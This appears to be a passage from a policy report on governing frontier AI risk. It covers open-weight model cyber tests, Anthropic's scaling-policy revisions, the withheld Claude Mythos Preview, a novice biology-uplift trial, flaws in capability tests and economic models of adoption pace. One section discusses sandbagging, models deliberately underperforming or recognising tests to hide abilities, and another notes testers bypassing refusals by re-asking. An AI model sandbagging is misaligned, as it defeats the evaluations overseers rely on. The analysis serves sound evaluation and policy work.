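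*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a case where the risk attributed to a release depended on the baseline. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so the release added little risk compared with them, even though that level of knowledge might be dangerous. A regulator could avoid a baseline that rises with each new open model by comparing every release with the risk on a fixed date.

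### What the monitoring found

Governments carried out much of the testing that NTIA wanted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated the model's general ability equal to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the runway for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. It tested again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two other analysts have measured the gap with combined test scores: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight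 Models?*

| Source | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Leading models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published November 2026) | About 5 months |
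| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July 2026 the two governments' institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

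But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that it could break into a well-run bank. Four months later, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public. On three harder networks, that model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

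Open models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards made little difference, because the testers got around the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. AISI has found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems. Open models are only months behind in general ability, so they may have similar knowledge. None of these tests measured whether a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

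These results change the 2024 analysis of hacking. Open models can now not only find flaws but also carry out parts of an attack, and nobody can monitor or ban their users. Defenders still get the best tools first, but only by a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now doubt that the balance still favours defence. The marginal risk of the best open models, compared with closed ones, no longer looks low. But the marginal risk of another open model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro is still close to zero, and the American models that a US ban could stop are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

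### What Washington did with the evidence

American policy mostly developed without reference to NTIA's plan. The January 2025 export framework did not restrict open weights, as Just Security notes. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. This was the kind of early warning NTIA had wanted officials to watch for, but the government appears to have had no threshold in place. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, the first American export control on an AI model itself. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost immediately and promoted it as a model without borders. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the restricted models, but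 it spread beyond anyone's control, while Anthropic could still switch off its own models.

In July some officials proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press, they wanted to retaliate against Chinese developers for allegedly training on the answers of American models, which is as much a commercial grievance as a safety one. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies warned against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*), arguing that restrictions would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems. By mid-October there was still no ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American open models.

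### Whether waiting was right

People who defend the wait can argue that a ban in 2024 would have blocked useful models and prevented little harm. NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, helped a would-be weapon maker more than the internet did. Since then, nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to an open model, and researchers, small companies and security defenders have used open models for more than two years. An American ban also would not have bound DeepSeek, whose January 2025 release showed that Chinese developers could build capable open models. Those models would have faced less competition under a ban.

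Critics can reply that Washington lost the choice by default. NTIA had admitted that any restriction would depend heavily on other countries' cooperation. The warning came in April 2026, and by November an open model had matched the best closed models of June, so a prepared government would have had at most seven months to respond. But the developer was Chinese, and Washington had no direct power to stop the release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are now Chinese and urges the United States to build safer ones.

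The critics are right that the option was gone by the time the evidence arrived, but an early ban probably would not have preserved it. Raschka puts Amazon's open model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Banning Ergo would still leave the public with Kimi, which is almost three months more advanced. The decision not to ban open weights in 2024 therefore looks sound. The government's mistake was to then test models without deciding what result would make it act, and without securing the foreign cooperation that any restriction would need.

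Defenders can still use the evidence to estimate roughly how long they have to repair their systems. The evidence may also justify controls on the computers that run open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Model size creates one possible chokepoint. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Few people own a machine that can run such a model, so most users have to rent one from a company that governments could require to check its customers. These checks would hinder an amateur more than a foreign state, and they will matter less as smaller models improve.

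### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages, delaying the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It might first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem appears. NTIA listed mandatory staged release among the restrictions a government could impose.

Moonshot already does a short version of this. It opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released their test results, including that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still published the weights, and the tests could not change that decision because the testers had no authority over the company.

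The eleven days were also too short for thorough testing, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment has to examine what an open model can do after someone has retrained it to cause harm. Testers usually need the weights for that, but sharing them could lead to a leak. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked online in 2023. Giving the weights to a few testers working on secure government computers would be safer than giving them to a long list of approved researchers.

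Staging also gives defenders more time. In the earlier hospital example, another three months would let the fast defenders finish before attackers got the model, but the slow ones would still have 825 of their 1,000 flaws unfixed. Honest users would have to wait for the weights, but they could use the hosted version in the meantime, so a delay harms them much less than a ban would.

A waiting period that applied only in the United States would do little while Chinese developers lead. Beijing may be open to a common rule. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing has apparently considered restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "controllability" in a July speech, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them.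 A shared delay of a few months would be a smaller concession for either government than a ban, and each could check the other's compliance by watching when the weights appeared.

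## Testing a model before deciding who may use it

Testing is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for open weights, because the developer can still change who uses it after a bad result. Since 2023, several companies have also promised to adopt specific safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first of these promises and has since rewritten it.

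### Promises tied to test results

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or even its further development. Holden Karnofsky and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea in 2023, and Karnofsky explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

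Karnofsky's main example concerns a malicious person who wants to make a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. If a model's advice would give them more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing such a weapon, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably withhold the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't keep the model at all.

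People can accept this rule even if they disagree about when such a model will arrive. Those who expect it soon will expect the safeguards to start soon, while sceptics will expect to pay for little more than the tests. Similarly, in the licensing example, anyone who put the probability of danger between about 0.21 and 0.90 could agree to license after an alarm.

The ideal test of whether a model can help novices make a biological weapon would give them a laboratory and the model, ask them to make one, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute harmless organisms, but this is still slow and expensive, so most developers instead ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of work, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing is only weak evidence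 that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he hoped that regulators would turn the tested promises into law. SB 53 and the European rules now require developers to publish such policies, but SB 53 lets them choose the safeguards.

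### Stronger safeguards without a clear result

Anthropic's policy first made a real difference in May 2025, as the company prepared to release Claude Opus 4. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below that threshold not to need these safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

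Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but adopted the safeguards because it could not rule this out, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. Its policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was well below the threshold.

The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. This limit makes it hard to copy a file as large as a frontier model unnoticed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company might remove the safeguards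 if it later found that Opus 4 did not need them.

Adding the classifiers was sensible given what Anthropic knew. They take some extra computing power and sometimes block a legitimate question, but the company could switch them off in a day. If the danger was real, leaving them out might have contributed to mass deaths. The test did little to settle whether it was real. When a result is unclear, the decision follows the default written into the rule, and here that default had only small drawbacks.

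By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic to work on the policy, wrote that after nine months the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

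A precaution that was meant to last until the tests were done has therefore become permanent. This does little harm when the precaution is a classifier. But the temporary licensing law discussed earlier could become permanent in the same way, because it lapses only after a clean result, which the evaluators might never be able to give.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also changed a footnote so that its new security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal the weights. It reasoned that a widely shared jailbreak would put the model in far more dangerous hands than a theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion about a week before the standard took effect.

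### The cost of keeping a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, although a clause let it relax its standards if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that reaching one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results were not very persuasive, and the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. RAND had described the security needed to keep model weights from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

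Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old rules affected the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but his account comes from inside the company and outsiders can't easily check it.

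Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights against most state hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals.

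Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and remained current in early December, still commits the company to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Both seem unlikely while several companies are within months of one another and some publish little about their safeguards. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise to.

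The licensing example shows how an honest promise can go wrong. A government that starts with a 0.3 probability of danger should license after an alarm from the 90% test if licensing loses 40 points in the harmless future. If the loss turns out to be more than about 63 points, the government would do better to ignore the alarm and rely on its defences. A government that had promised to license before knowing the loss would then have to break its promise or do the wrong thing. It might also be tempted to avoid the choice by deciding that the alarm never sounded.

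Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the changes to Anthropic's policy as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

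The critics are right that outsiders should now discount any company's promise to stop at some future threshold. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy just when it starts to bind, and it has the most reason to do so when keeping the promise would hurt it most. A law would not remove the uncertainty about how much a company would lose by stopping, but it would bind competitors too, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for backing out. Companies can still make credible promises when they know what keeping them will take, such as promises to run a test or publish its results.

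Some evidence suggests that the softer rules work as Karnofsky hoped. The policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Under the old rules, meeting it would have required a pause or a slowdown. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build, and its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself. A company may find it easier to admit this when the admission has milder consequences, though Anthropic had also redefined the threshold several times since February.

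Non-binding goals can also produce results. In February Anthropic set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, so this is better evidence of effort than of safety.

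### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, this was because the model, working by itself, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, sometimes chaining several into one attack. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software.

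No if-then commitment required Anthropic to restrict the model. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the model's safety documentation as saying that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions had listed hacking as something to keep assessing, but version 3 had dropped that six weeks earlier. Anthropic therefore based its most important restriction on a model on a judgement made at the time, about a danger its published triggers didn't cover. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that the risks people were preparing for might not be the ones that mattered most.

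Outside tests supported the claim that the model was a real advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British institute AISI found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. As Quinn reported, AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came two months later. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

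Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The gap appeared only after researchers tested the version Anthropic's partners were using and made harder tests.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. The best counter-example is curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised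 four false alarms. The model's clearest advantage was wasting less of people's time, because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

#### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress had come to depend on how quickly people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calculated that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired only 97. Some maintainers asked for slower reporting so that they could keep up.

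At that rate, repairing the remaining flaws would take almost two years. It will probably take less time, because many reports had only just arrived and the count leaves out repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own software. Even so, these maintainers look more like the slow defenders in the hospital example. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

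The length of the head start depends on who might attack. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Anthropic's model, so Anthropic's lead over its main rival may have lasted about five weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to a weaker model, while vetted organisations could use a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. Attackers who wanted similar abilities without safeguards had to wait until November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders therefore had about seven months before the capability was beyond anyone's control.

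Anthropic used part of that time to widen access, inviting about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a private company still chose who could defend themselves first, and organisations it did not choose had to rely on others to find and repair flaws in shared software.

#### Whether to withhold it

Many security specialists thought governments and the press had overreacted. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about how it would perform in the field. OpenAI had already raised a false alarm in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless.

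Withholding Mythos Preview was still a good decision on the evidence available in April. If the sceptics were right, ordinary customers went without a better model for about two months and Anthropic lost some revenue. If they were wrong, an immediate release would have given criminals the means to attack software faster than anyone could repair it. Anthropic could also reverse the restriction at any time, and later did. The decision would have been harder to defend if the company had reserved the model for itself or a few favoured customers for a year, since the benefit was limited by how fast maintainers could work.

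### Help for novices in the laboratory

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking because a model can't do the physical work itself. The best public test of whether AI helps people do that work is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026).

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Each participant attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

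Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these numbers, runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The difference is far from statistically significant.

The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI, though none was statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chance of success, or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also probably got further through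 the tasks they failed.

This result is good evidence that the mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, even though such models did well on written biology tests, but it is much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. The trial would probably have missed a doubling, which would matter a great deal to a security agency.

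The trial also doesn't show whether later models, such as those available in late 2026, can help a novice. The participants used systems that were at least six months old when the trial was published and are well over a year old now. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, and people have had more practice using AI.

Anthropic has had to judge its later models without running a trial like this for each one. Its current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace experts of whom the world has perhaps only a few hundred, and so help a well-funded team create a new weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

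In September 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. The higher threshold is especially hard to test because assembling a comparison group of the world's leading weapons specialists is harder than recruiting 153 novices. Anthropic also revised the definition of the higher threshold in May, so the record of judgements against the new definition is short.

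Little would have changed at Anthropic if Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold. Under its policy, the company would have extended its existing protections to more kinds of use and sent recommendations to policymakers. A better test of this capability would therefore be more useful to a government, which could tighten controls on materials and laboratories, than to Anthropic, which runs the current test.

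### How flaws in a test change its value

A test with known error rates can't make a careful decision-maker worse off on average, because they can ignore any result that isn't informative enough. But trusting a test too much can do real damage. In the licensing example, the 90% test was worth 4.5 points to a government that licensed after an alarm and dropped its defences after a clean result. The table shows how a flaw in the test would change that value, and compares this plan with a more cautious one in which the government keeps its defences after a clean result. The numbers are again invented.

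| Flaw | Real dangers caught | False alarms | Value if a clean result ends the defences | Value if the defences stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Testers get too little out of the model | 60% | 10% | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| A dangerous model hides its ability a third of the time | 60% | 20% | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| 40% of dangers appear only in a later model | 54% | 20% | −4.1 | 0.0 |
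| The developer reports only half of all alarms | 45% | 10% | −3.5 | 1.6 |

#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it tools or several attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was small (Anthropic, 2026). A poor score shows only that the model is safe in the hands of people who try no harder than the testers did, and a determined attacker may try harder.

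An alarm from a weak test is still worth acting on. If a model shows a dangerous ability when testers have barely tried to draw it out, the ability is probably real, unless the model has memorised the answers. In the table, weak elicitation halves the false alarms, and the test keeps most of its value as long as the government doesn't relax after a clean result.

#### Models that perform below their ability

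A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists include that this conclusion could be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Sandbagging reduces the test's value more than weak elicitation does because it occurs mainly in dangerous models. Harmless models have no dangerous capabilities to hide, so the test still raises false alarms about them while missing more of the dangerous ones. Both flaws reduce detection to 60% in the table, but the test is worth 3.0 points with weak elicitation and only 0.5 with sandbagging. Extra effort by testers also helps less against sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform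 on a more thorough one too.

#### Results that go out of date

A clean test result applies only to the model tested, and developers may release a more capable one within months. One option is to test more often, but Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and it changed the interval to six months. Another is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky recommended leaving a buffer for this reason, and Anthropic took a similar approach in November when it decided to count the models it expected to build. This approach relies on a forecast instead of a measurement, and other people may reasonably dispute the forecast.

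An old alarm is still a reason to act, because a capability found in one model will usually be present in the next, but an old clean result may be worthless, because newer models may have dangers that the tested model lacked. In the example, the test loses all its value if about 40% of dangers appear only in models released after the test.

#### Developers that test themselves

Anthropic sets most of its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. Williams and Freund compare this to grading one's own homework. Karnofsky describes pressure to find that models fall below the thresholds, and his account suggests that the problem is worst when crossing a threshold has severe consequences. A government that attaches a heavy penalty to a developer's own test result may therefore receive fewer reports of crossed thresholds, even if nobody lies, because most results near a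 threshold are open to interpretation.

Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviewers of some Risk Reports, who may publish their disagreements. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview were a better check, because a government body ran them and published a limit on its conclusions. But outside testers can't remove the other flaws. They may have less time with a model than its developer has, and a model can hide its abilities from them too.

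Officials rarely know which of these flaws a test has, or how serious they are, so the cautious plan in the table is useful. It avoids a loss in every flawed case, and gives up 1.3 points if the test is as good as it looks. Anthropic has followed a similar plan by keeping its biological weapons classifiers through more than a year of inconclusive tests. The plan suits safeguards that cost little to maintain. If they were expensive, a government would have to find out how reliable the test was before deciding whether it could afford to keep them.

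## Speed limits that change as regulators learn

An if-then commitment sets the response to a danger before anyone knows how burdensome that response will be, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitments once the burden became clear. A regulator could instead limit how fast companies build or spread AI, and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. Economists have studied when this makes sense for a technology whose harms people are still discovering. Their answers depend largely on whether people learn about the harm by waiting, because the truth emerges over time however little they use the technology, or by doing, because they have to use it to find out.

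### Waiting and doing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can move from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster, but it may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't return to the old one. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

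In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully, starting slowly and speeding up later. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the potential damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the very large benefits to come. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology's output is worth; if the damage would be smaller, it is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, so the 40- and 60-year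 figures are illustrations.

Firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxing its use more heavily in sectors where firms ignore more of the damage or would find it harder to switch back. If a government can't tax each sector differently, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe, and letting firms in the other sectors choose freely.

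Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that this advice assumes society can learn about a technology without using it. He assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use, and that wider use makes this more likely, so society learns nothing during a pause. He recommends faster adoption where people can reverse it, together with spending on ways to limit any harm that appears. He would also fund several different designs of AI, so that regulators have a safer one to turn to if the leading design proves harmful.

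Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Official testers measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview while only selected organisations could use it. But Gans notes that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond. Testing a single model will not show how students' motivation changes once all of them have AI that can do their assignments.

### A two-period example

Suppose that deploying an AI system yields 1 point in each of two periods if the system is safe and loses 2 points in each if it is harmful. Nobody can undo the deployment, both periods count equally, and everyone learns whether the system is safe after the first. Let *q* be the probability that the system is safe. Deploying now has an expected value of 2[*q* − 2(1 − *q*)] = 6*q* − 4, which is positive when *q* is above 2/3. A society that waits will deploy in the second period only if the system proves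 safe, so waiting has an expected value of *q*. Waiting is better whenever *q* is below 0.8. When *q* is between 2/3 and 0.8, the option value of waiting means society should delay even a deployment with positive expected value.

A firm that bears half of the harm loses only 1 point per period from a harmful system. Deploying now is worth 4*q* − 2 to the firm, so it deploys once *q* passes 2/3. At *q* = 0.7, the firm expects 0.8 points from deploying and 0.7 from waiting. For society, deploying has an expected value of only 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for waiting.

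Now suppose that only deployment reveals whether the system is safe. A society that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting halves its expected gain. It should deploy at once if *q* is above 2/3 and never deploy otherwise. If it could undo the deployment, trying the system would be worth 4*q* − 2, because a harmful system would do damage for only one period. The table gives the probability of safety above which society should deploy immediately.

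| How people learn the truth | Deployment is permanent | Deployment can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Only by deploying | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Society could also deploy to only some users at first. Following Gans, suppose that a permanent trial with a share *x* of users reveals a harmful system with probability *x*, and that society deploys to everyone else if no harm appears. At *q* = 0.7, a society that couldn't learn would deploy to everyone at once, for 0.2 points, while the best trial reaches 58% of users and is worth 0.30 points. At *q* = 0.65, a society that couldn't learn would never deploy, but a trial with 46% of users is worth 0.10 points. The chance to learn therefore leads an optimistic society to deploy more slowly and a pessimistic one to deploy sooner, which is Gans's general result for permanent adoption.

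These trials are large because a small one would usually miss the harm. If a trial with 5% of users revealed most problems, society could start with a much smaller one. Tewari finds that pilots play a similar role inside companies. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, but not immediate deployment. A company that can learn enough about its own needs should pilot early and commit later.

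### A quota for firms that know more than the regulator

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator and the firm see the same evidence. In practice, AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, and officials may not know how much more. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm may be learning privately.

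In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its level can only rise, because people can't forget how to build something. For AI, the level might be the amount of compute used to train the largest models. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial. The firm learns more as it develops the technology and, given the same evidence, wants to take it at least as far as the regulator would.

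The best rule has a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as the firm develops the technology, and a hard quota, which is a level the firm may not exceed. The quota is the level *L*\* that maximises

[*U*(*μ*₀, *l*) − *U*(*μ*₀, 0)] + *V*(*μ*₀, *l*)

where *l* is the level, *μ*₀ is the starting probability, and *U* and *V* are the expected payoffs of the firm and society. The fee equals the firm's whole expected gain from reaching the quota.

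Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this rule with a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test a product without immediately facing all the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had created some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The quota in the model is much stricter than a real sandbox because it binds every firm, while a sandbox usually gives a temporary exemption to companies that volunteer.

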